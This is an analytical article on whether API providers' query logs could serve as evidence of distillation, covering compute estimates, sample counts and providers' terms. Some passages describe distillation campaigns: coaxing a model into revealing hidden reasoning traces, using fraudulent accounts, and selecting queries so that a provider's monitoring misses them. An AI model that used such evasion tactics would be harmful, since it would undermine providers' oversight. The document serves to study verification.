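# Distillation through API queries: can usage logs replace compute as evidence of capability transfer?

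## How distillation through an API works and what it leaves on record

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models because a large model is expensive to run, and a small one trained on its outputs can keep much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers also sell access to many of the strongest models over the internet, so a competitor can buy answers from one of them and train its own model on those. This became a political issue in 2025, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to train its own model R1, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

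The accusation matters for verification, which means checking whether a company or country is following a rule or agreement about AI. Many proposals for verification rely on records of the computing used in training. A student model trained on answers bought from another company may need little computing of its own, but the seller keeps a record of each sale. The question is whether those sales records could serve as evidence of distillation, as computing records do for large training runs.

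### One request, followed into the training file

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at analysing data. It opens an account with a provider, the company that runs the teacher model, and receives a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. The developer's program then automatically sends requests, with the key attached, to the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software query a hosted model and receive answers. Anthropic, the AI company that runs the Claude models, published an approximation of such a request in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post that accuses three Chinese developers of these attacks. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that a prompt like this may seem benign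 on its own.

The provider's servers split the request into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The teacher processes them and generates its answer one token at a time. The provider then returns the finished answer and charges the account by the token. A request and its answer make up an exchange.

The developer's program adds each request and its answer to a training file, perhaps after discarding poor answers. The provider logs the account, the time, the lengths of the request and answer, technical metadata such as the network address the request came from, and, if the provider keeps it, the text itself. It stores payment details separately in its account records. Anthropic bases its accusations on network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and the timing of traffic across accounts.

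The provider's log does not show what the customer did with an answer after receiving it, whether that was training a model, testing a product or discarding the text. The account name also does not establish who controls the account.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation is older than today's chatbots, and in its original form the student model received much more than the teacher's answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A model that sorts pictures into categories assigns a probability to every category, including the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a picture of a BMW has only a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot.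 A student that learns to reproduce the full set of probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets, also learns which categories the teacher treats as similar.

Since the informative probabilities are often tiny, the method first flattens them. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each category i and turns the scores into probabilities qᵢ by the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take some invented scores: 10 for the BMW, 4 for the garbage truck, 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities come to about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and a student could ignore the last two at almost no cost. At T = 5 they come to about 70%, 21% and 9%, and it no longer can. The student trains at the raised temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use.

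The effect was large in the paper's first test, on images of handwritten digits. A big network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the big network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they adjusted how readily it predicted that digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

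Language models also produce a set of probabilities for each token they write. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate web pages, points out that methods using these probabilities need a teacher that exposes them and a student with the same token vocabulary. A provider that sells answers through an API normally returns only the text. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a method for text-only access, calls such access the practical reality for anyone who distils GPT-5 or Claude.

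Training on text alone is the simpler procedure. The developer has many pairs of a request x and the teacher's answer y, and adjusts the student so that the quantity

−log q(y | x)

becomes as small as possible on average, where q(y | x) is the probability that the student would itself have given the answer y to the request x. A developer would do exactly the same with answers written by people. Each answer is a single sample of what the teacher might have written, so the student never sees the near misses that soft targets would have shown it. Hinton and colleagues observed that soft targets often let a small model learn from much less data. A developer that has to do without them should therefore, other things being equal, need more exchanges.

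Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested text-only training at Microsoft. They took 200,000 requests from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, obtained an answer to each from GPT-5-Chat, and trained five smaller models on the results. GPT-4o then scored replies to 500 requests held back from training. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 44.0 to 47.6, while the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters rose only from 50.0 to 50.6.

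The researchers' own variant did better. It adds a second model, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the student's replies from the teacher's, and it rewards the student for replies that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. The Qwen student trained this way scored 52.1, which means only that a judge rated its replies to everyday chat requests about as highly as GPT-5's, not that the two models are equally capable. Both methods used the same 200,000 answers, all to requests from a collection of ordinary conversations. The discriminator runs on the student developer's own machines, so a provider could not tell from its log which method a customer had used.

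### What a developer can collect

A teacher model can supply four kinds of output for training a student model. Answers are the most obvious. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* mentions the teacher's reasoning and its judgements about which answers are better, and Anthropic's account adds ready-made tasks. Each kind leaves rather different entries in a query log.

With answers, the developer wants the finished text, and the exchange looks like any other purchase.

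Reasoning traces are harder to get. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and OpenAI notes that it can contain information the answer leaves out. In a later post, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls these traces the most valuable kind of data for a distiller. Providers therefore withhold them, and OpenAI's users normally see the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. A developer that wants more must get the model to produce it. Anthropic describes requests that gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The result is a reconstruction, which may not match the working that led to the original answer. A more direct approach is to manipulate the model into repeating the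 hidden trace itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a campaign of this kind, with the earliest activity in July 2026.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well, so the developer needs something that can score many attempts. According to Anthropic, one of the accused developers used Claude as the scorer by sending it grading tasks with a rubric (a list of marking criteria). In this kind of exchange, the request contains the student's attempt and the reply may be only a number, so the student can learn without training on the teacher's text. A provider that keeps the text of its exchanges would then have samples of the student's writing in its log.

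Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, and a teacher can write those too. Anthropic says that distillers may want tens of thousands of unique tasks. Once the developer has the tasks and a way to check solutions, it can keep training the student for as long as its own chips allow, without sending the provider another request.

### Theft, hosted fine-tuning and a company's own models

Distillation and the theft of a model's weights leave different evidence, though news reports often describe distillation as model theft. Someone who copies the file that holds the weights, the parameters set by training, has the teacher model itself. A distiller trains a student model on the teacher's outputs and does not need the file. In the campaign that OpenAI describes, the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. Tiwari (2026), in the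 legal analysis *Learning or Extraction?*, observes that a distiller can pay for access, comply with the rate limits and hold valid accounts throughout. The campaigns in Anthropic's post, however, ran through thousands of accounts that the company calls fraudulent. Even so, an investigator has to look for distillation among a provider's ordinary sales, rather than for a break-in or a leak as with stolen weights.

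Many providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which differs from distillation. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of its own model on them, and the customer uses the result through the API. The provider does the computing, can inspect the examples and keeps the weights. In distillation, examples leave the provider's servers and are used to train a model that the provider may never see.

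A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one uses the same technique as a rival that buys answers. Anthropic calls distilling one's own model a legitimate method that leading developers use routinely. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recognise the technique as legitimate and useful in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The rival, however, lacks permission and doesn't control the record, whereas a company that distils its own model holds the teacher, the student and the log. OpenAI calls the unauthorised use adversarial distillation. Anthropic calls it distillation attacks, which *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines as covert, industrial-scale campaigns to replicate one model's capabilities in another without the original developer's authorisation.

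### Why monitoring proposals watch compute

Compute, the processing power used in training, appeals to would-be monitors because large training runs need large physical facilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the case. The developer of a leading model has to run tens of thousands of specialised chips together, typically for weeks or months, in a building that may draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Such a site is hard to hide, and whoever controls the chips can cut off a user's access. Inspectors can count the chips and work out how fast they calculate. A rule can therefore set a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which it applies, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Chip production is also concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced chips,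 and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

The same paper rates compute high for detectability, and data, algorithms and trained models low. It does not claim that compute gives a complete view, because a satellite image of a data centre does not show which models are inside. To find that out, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda, lists as open questions whether anyone can detect a large training run while protecting the developer's privacy, and whether patterns in processor use reliably separate training from other work. Distillation through an API adds a different difficulty, because the large run took place earlier, on the teacher's side, and the student's developer brings in data, which is hard to monitor. However, the API provider sells that data and keeps records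 of its sales.

### The argument for query logs

The case for using those accounts in place of compute records has six premises.

1. The student's training uses too little compute to notice. If it used a lot, compute monitoring would pick it up anyway, and the log would only add detail.
2. A useful transfer needs many queries. A few hundred well-chosen requests could easily disappear in a large provider's traffic.
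3. The logs allow a provider to tell these queries from ordinary use. Honest customers also send similar requests in bulk, for instance to test software, and a method that flags too many of them has a high false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test flags.
4. The evidence ties the queries to a named developer and to a trained model. The first half of this is attribution, the step from accounts to an organisation. The second half is needed because a company may buy answers and never train on them.
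5. No comparable route avoids the log. A developer might instead learn from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run out of its maker's sight, or acquire answers that somebody else has collected.
6. A verifier can obtain the log and trust it. The verifier is the party that must judge whether another has kept an agreement. It may be a foreign government, and the log is a private company's file.

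How many of these premises a verifier needs depends on what it wants to establish. To show that one developer distilled one model, it needs queries that stand out in the log, evidence linking them to the developer and the model, and reason to trust the log (premises 3, 4 and 6). To be confident that nobody has distilled a model in secret, it also needs premises 2 and 5, because a log without suspicious entries is weak evidence if a transfer can be very small or happen by another route. Compute monitoring aims at this more demanding assurance. An inspector who has accounted for the use of every large cluster in a country can conclude that no large training run took place there.

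## How much computing and how many queries a transfer takes

Under premises 1 and 2, training the student takes little compute but many queries to the teacher. Published figures allow an estimate of both amounts, which depend heavily on what the developer wants the student to learn.

### One transfer in numbers

Developers estimate the compute for training a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

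Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to change each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

DeepSeek supplies a realistic case. Along with its reasoning model R1, the company released six smaller models, the R1-Distill series, which it had trained on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1-style reasoning traces with answers. Take a student with 32 billion parameters, assume 5,000 tokens per sample, and let the student go through the data twice. It then trains on 8 billion tokens, and

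C ≈ 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example takes about 1/6,500 of that. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform a little under 10¹⁵ operations per second. A developer that achieves 40% of that rate would need roughly 1,000 hours on one chip, or less than six days on a server with eight.

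The assumptions are close to what DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The data set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, and the student models were trained on it for two or three passes. By these figures, training the 32-billion-parameter student took between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, took less than a thousandth of the threshold. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the formula in its experiments because the formula undercounts the computation small models need for long inputs. The correction shrinks as models grow, so it could not raise these estimates to the threshold.

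Suppose an outside developer bought the same samples through an API. The provider would log 800,000 exchanges and about 4 billion output tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, the bill would come to $80,000. DeepSeek prices the chips it used for R1 at $2 an hour, and at that rate the training would cost about $2,000. The developer would spend about forty times as much on answers as on computing, and nearly all of the total would appear in the provider's billing records.

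If anything, 800,000 is too low, because DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. A buyer who did the same would also pay for the rejected answers, and at four answers per question the log would contain about 3 million exchanges. DeepSeek itself left no such record because it owned the teacher model.

Premises 1 and 2 therefore both hold with a wide margin for a transfer of this kind, but the margin on premise 2 shrinks quickly when the developer chooses its samples well.

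### How few samples are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest data set that would teach an existing model to reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, sent each one to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model through its API, and stored the reasoning trace and the answer. They then removed failed requests, badly formatted questions, and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose a final set of 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces.

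The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that is roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one-millionth of the European threshold. The student's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for secondary-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also kept the model from ending its reasoning too early. The teacher scored 60.0%.

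The choice of samples mattered a great deal. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool brought the student only to 36.7%, while training on the full 59,000 brought it to 53.3% and took 394 chip-hours. The small difference between the full pool and the selected set is weak evidence that either is better. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the researchers' 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the selected set to 20 points in favour of the full pool.

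Muennighoff and colleagues also compared their model with others of the same size that had learned from reasoning traces.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Teacher | Training samples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the s1 starting point | – | – | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
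| s1, with longer reasoning enforced | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of samples but scored 20 points apart on AIME, so the number of samples alone is a poor predictor of performance. Among models trained on R1's outputs, an almost fifty-fold increase in data added about nine points, or three problems. Most of the improvement seems to come from the first samples, and a developer that wants the rest has to collect far more.

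DeepSeek reports a similar pattern in a much larger model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, scored 15.6% on AIME before any training in reasoning. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) with only thousands of worked examples raised the score to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. Training on the 800,000 samples, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning, raised it to 79.8%. The initial worked examples came from another DeepSeek model, but a developer could have bought a similar number from a competitor in an afternoon.

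The number of training samples can differ widely from the number of log entries. Google's log would contain some 59,000 requests for the 1,000 samples in s1. The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the two Qwen models' attempts at each question. If each grade took one request, this added about 100,000 exchanges to Anthropic's log.

A developer that wanted to stay unnoticed could avoid most of this. It could use its own machines to filter out questions that are too easy before sending any to the teacher, or it could reuse somebody else's selection. Muennighoff and colleagues published their data and later built an improved version of the model with traces from R1 instead of Gemini's. A developer that sends 1,000 published questions to a new teacher leaves about 1,000 log entries, each of which looks like a request for help with mathematics.

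Agentic skills probably take more queries to transfer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by editing files and running tests, and it calls the teacher at each step, so one complete demonstration of a 40-step task leaves 40 exchanges in the log. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, and says both companies targeted agentic skills. Assuming 40 steps per task, those exchanges amount to about 410,000 demonstrations, around half the number of samples used to train R1-Distill. The campaigns therefore look smaller than the raw counts suggest, though the true number of steps per task is unknown.

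### Skills the base model already has

s1's developers hypothesize that the 1,000 traces only activated a reasoning ability that Qwen had already gained from its initial training, which included large amounts of reasoning among trillions of tokens. The starting scores are consistent with this. Before training on the traces, the student could already solve 84% of the problems in MATH500, another collection of competition problems.

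An experiment at DeepSeek that used no demonstrations provides better support. To train R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1, the company gave DeepSeek-V3-Base questions with known answers and rewarded it for correct results in the requested format. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek concludes that base models have considerable potential for reasoning before any such training. It also notes that the web pages in V3's training data contained many worked solutions, and that some pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason without a deliberate transfer, although its base model had been trained on some text from other models.

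In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned weak base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers judged the models' answers to 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of them as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects they improved little or got worse.

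Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task had a different outcome. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, modelled on a standard test. Student models trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The researchers argued that broad imitation would require either a data set approaching the size used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, or a better base model. They recommended the better base model.

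Better base models largely explain why 1,000 traces achieved in 2025 what 150 million tokens had not achieved in 2023. A few thousand samples can sharpen one narrow skill or draw out an ability that a strong base model has but rarely uses. Supplying a large body of knowledge that the student never acquired takes much more data, whether the developer buys it from a teacher or finds it elsewhere.

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple, measured the relation between data and learning more systematically. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In the law that they fitted to the results, the student's error depends on the teacher's error and on a term of the form

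(A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other letters are positive constants. As D grows, the term shrinks, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. It contains no minimum, no number of tokens below which the student learns nothing. A verifier who hopes for a natural lower limit on the size of a transfer gets no help from it.

The students in these experiments were pretrained on the teacher's full probabilities, not just its text, and the experiments measured average prediction error rather than any particular skill. The constants therefore do not carry over to reasoning traces, but two findings probably apply more widely. First, a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, because a weak student cannot imitate a teacher that is too much stronger. Second, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training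 only up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary training does as well. Distillation therefore helps most when the developer has little compute, which is also when monitoring compute is least likely to detect it.

### Compute that the example leaves out

The worked example counts only the final training on the teacher's answers. One can object that it leaves out the base model's pretraining. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute in the example. An inspector with access to the data centre could hardly miss a run of that size.

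The objection is right about the total, but it does little to make compute monitoring a useful check on distillation. Even V3's pretraining falls below 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of three. The student's developer also need not have trained the base model. DeepSeek built its six distilled models on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, and a distiller can download such models for free. If a company does pretrain its own base model, an inspector who detects the run learns only that the company has a model worth improving, because the run happens before the distillation and would look the same without it.

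Reinforcement learning on tasks that the teacher wrote is a more serious problem for premise 1. DeepSeek's practice material for R1 included about 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic. A teacher could write that many in 80,000 exchanges, a tenth of the number in the worked example. The computing comes afterwards, when the student is trained on the questions. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, more than 5 million in all, and the training occupied 512 of DeepSeek's own chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek reports a total of 147,000 chip-hours for R1, including R1-Zero and data preparation, compared with roughly 1,000 in the worked example.

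That is still a small amount of compute relative to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with similar computing speed. At 40% utilization, 147,000 hours come to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the real figure is probably lower because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. A developer could repeat the whole effort more than forty times before reaching the threshold. But DeepSeek's figures date from January 2025, and reinforcement learning has grown since. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in a 2026 post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that reinforcement learning now accounts for a considerably larger share of a model's final performance. As developers devote more compute to it, premise 1 becomes less secure for transfers that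 depend on reinforcement learning.

Anthropic goes further and argues that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, and concludes that limits on chip sales also limit distillation. This holds for the largest campaigns and for the reinforcement learning that may follow them, but not for a transfer like s1, which took 7 chip-hours. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's reply to Anthropic's accusations in Interconnects, estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 400 billion tokens for one pass takes 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 53,000 hours on an H100. A company needs a proper cluster for that, though a thousand chips would finish in a little over two days. The run would still be 130 times below the threshold.

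Lambert also thinks one reason developers short of chips turn to APIs is that they can pay a provider to produce synthetic training data instead of producing it on their own processors. They are then partly buying computing, because the provider's chips run the teacher. If the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token, an invented figure, producing 4 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly half of what the student's own training takes. The provider can count this portion exactly, but an inspector at the student's data centre cannot see it.

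### The $5.6 million training cost

DeepSeek became famous for its low reported costs. Its technical report on V3 gives a figure of $5.6 million, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it omits the true cost of the data they allege DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

The sum is plausible as the price of one training run, and no large amount of computing seems to be missing from it. Chips running at 40% of their peak speed take about 2.3 million chip-hours to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs $4.6 million at $2 an hour. But renting chips for the final run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek estimates that the later training for R1 cost a further $294,000, again for chip time alone. That total excludes its preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

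Whether counting purchased data would change the total much depends on how one values it. The agencies cite "billions of tokens" for six Chinese companies combined. Ten billion output tokens at $20 per million cost $200,000, less than 4% of the disputed sum. At Lambert's higher estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, the bill would be $3 million to $8 million, which is large enough to matter. The agencies may instead mean the money that American companies spent to build the teacher models, which is a reasonable measure of what a distiller saves. But that money would not appear in even an honest distiller's accounts, and DeepSeek never claimed that its figure included it.

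DeepSeek, by contrast, says that V3's pretraining used only ordinary web pages and e-books, that the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it did not add those answers on purpose. It says its own models generated the reasoning traces in the 800,000 samples, and it reused parts of an earlier V3 data set for the rest. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider check its version of the costs.

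### How much distillation explains

The American agencies and the sceptics disagree sharply about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe it as the core of these companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

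Lambert thinks that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the larger totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could make a meaningful difference to the later stages of training. For comparison, the data set for fine-tuning Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times that amount would be reasonable. He still would not call distillation a crucial factor, because turning a teacher's output into a better student takes research, some teachers make the student worse, and in reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts.

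In his later post, Lambert expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new field, such as the advanced physics problems on which American models lead. A first set of good answers gives the student a start, and a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follows. He also reports that teams working on open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller teacher often works better. He expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking.

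A researcher at the AI company Zyphra is more sceptical still in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), and argues that distilled data mostly gives reinforcement learning a place to start, because a model that never solves a task has no success to learn from. A developer without a teacher can use some extra compute to generate many attempts with its own model, then train on the best ones. The researcher thinks Chinese companies would lose only a convenience if American ones cut off access, since they could use this method or pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the researcher has an interest in the question. So do Anthropic, which sells access to the teacher, and Lambert, who builds open models.

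According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek compared large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model with distillation from R1, and concluded that direct training might not even match the distilled model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) interprets the result the same way. It therefore seems doubtful that a developer can replace a teacher model simply with more reinforcement learning when training a small model. The claim is stronger for large models, since R1-Zero scored almost as well on AIME as the finished R1. The later training stages still mattered for other skills. On a test of code editing in several programming languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%.

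Some of the disagreement arises because some people ask whether a company relied on distillation, while others ask how much distillation contributed to its model's performance. A company may build its whole data strategy around distillation, as the agencies allege, and still owe most of its model's performance to its own base model and reinforcement learning. Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same model with and without the teacher's data. Only the accused companies could run that comparison, and none has published one.

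Scores on public benchmarks cannot establish that distillation transferred capability. SCSP, an American policy organisation that is worried about distillation, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) that convergence does not establish causation. Using approximate values read off a chart, it compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, and finds a gap of 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Most of the narrowing thus came before or around late 2024, the earliest date that the agencies give for the alleged campaigns, and the gap then widened while the campaigns grew. This timing fits poorly with the idea that distillation drove the convergence, but doesn't refute it, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed and the gap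 might have widened more without distillation.

Some of the dates in the agencies' case also conflict. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may mean later versions of the two models, but they do not say so, and GPT-5 would still fall outside the stated period. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3.

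A provider's log could help settle a dispute like the one over K3, because it shows when linked accounts first queried a given teacher. Moonshot would still have to supply the date on which K3's training data was complete.

### What a count of queries can rule out

The published transfers used between about 1,000 samples, for s1, and 800,000, for R1-Distill, and the alleged campaigns involve tens of millions of exchanges. A provider that investigated every group of linked accounts buying more than 100,000 similar exchanges would notice a developer collecting a data set like R1-Distill's. It would miss the 59,000 requests behind s1, the 6,000 factual questions of 2023, and 80,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. If it lowered the limit to 1,000, it would have to investigate many ordinary customers.

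A log without large suspicious clusters therefore supports only the conclusion that nobody collected a broad data set from this provider through accounts it could link. A useful transfer could still have taken place. Premise 2 holds for broad sets of reasoning traces and probably for agentic skills, but it fails when the developer has a strong base model and wants to draw out one ability.

If an agreement is meant to delay a dangerous ability, a transfer that replaces months of work matters even when the student could have developed the ability alone. So even if a student that needs only 1,000 examples almost had the skill already, that is little comfort to a verifier. With 7 chip-hours and other people's questions, s1 came close to its teacher on AIME, while R1-Zero, a far larger model trained without a teacher, took about 100,000 chip-hours.

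Usage logs and compute records can also partly make up for each other's gaps. When a developer buys tasks but not answers, the log shows little, but the practice that follows uses far more compute than fine-tuning does. A verifier with access to both records could look for a moderate purchase of tasks followed by weeks of heavy processor use. Combining the records does not help detect a transfer that uses a few thousand well-chosen traces, because it takes very few queries and very little compute.

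The size of the smallest useful transfer will also change. Gudibande and colleagues found almost no broad gain from training on up to 150 million tokens, but two years later a better base model gained 23 points on AIME from 1,000 traces. If providers set a threshold for suspicious purchases using today's base models, it may be too high for the next generation. Whoever relies on it would have to repeat experiments like s1 whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

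## What providers' terms and the law forbid

A query log can be evidence of a breach only if some rule forbade what the customer did. Most of the rules that now apply to distillation are in the contracts customers accept when they open an account. Providers word these rules differently, so the same 50,000 exchanges can breach one company's terms and comply with another's.

### What four providers forbid

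OpenAI forbids business customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. That wording dates from May 2025 and remains in the version of the agreement that the US government approved for its own purchases in April 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from building a competing product, training competing AI models or helping anyone else do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar developers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. SpaceXSI, which succeeded xAI and sells the Grok models, has the broadest ban. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid business customers from training any AI system on the models' output unless an order form permits it.

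| Provider | Training the terms forbid | Training the provider expressly allows | Who owns the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Classifiers and similar models that the customer neither distributes nor sells; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service | The customer |
| Anthropic | Competing AI models | Specialised tools such as classifiers and semantic search | The customer, but Anthropic transfers its own rights only if the customer complies with the terms |
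| Google | Models that compete with services such as the Gemini API | None named | Google claims no ownership |
| SpaceXSI | Any AI system | Whatever an order form permits | The customer |

OpenAI's agreement defines dozens of terms, but not "compete." A few years ago, a software firm training a model to advise doctors would have looked like a customer of OpenAI, not a competitor. But the agreement now covers ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The range of models the clause forbids can therefore grow whenever a provider launches a product, even if the wording stays the same.

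xAI's *Terms of Service* used to forbid business customers to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with" its services. With the present ban on training any AI system, nobody has to decide what competes. An investigator would only have to show that the training took place, which is unfortunately the part that a log does not record.

None of the four clauses exempts research. OpenAI's exception for classifiers covers in-house use, but only for models whose main purpose is to categorise, classify or organise data. A company that trained a general assistant for its own staff would have to argue that the assistant does not compete with ChatGPT Enterprise, which the staff might otherwise have used.

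OpenAI also forbids reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Researchers often use "model extraction" to mean training a copy of a model from its answers. A university that did this to study the technique might therefore breach the agreement even if it never released the copy. Google similarly forbids attempts to extract or replicate the models behind its service.

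### Who may hold an account

OpenAI forbids customers from using its services, or offering access to them, outside a list of supported countries, and Google requires developers to be in an available region. Anthropic includes its own list of supported regions in its contract and can ask customers to verify their identity. None of the three companies supports mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic also excluded companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

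Usage logs are better evidence of these breaches than of forbidden training. A customer in an unsupported country has broken the terms by the time it receives its first answer, however it uses the answer. So has a customer that buys someone else's API key or spreads its requests over several accounts to avoid a usage limit, both of which OpenAI forbids. A provider can therefore close an account based on its own records, without proving distillation.

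However, a breach of this kind is weak evidence for a verifier, because many people in unsupported countries use forbidden accounts for ordinary work. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* reports that a House committee found vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao openly reselling access to Claude, and that the top listings showed 50,000 transactions.

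### Developers that allow distillation

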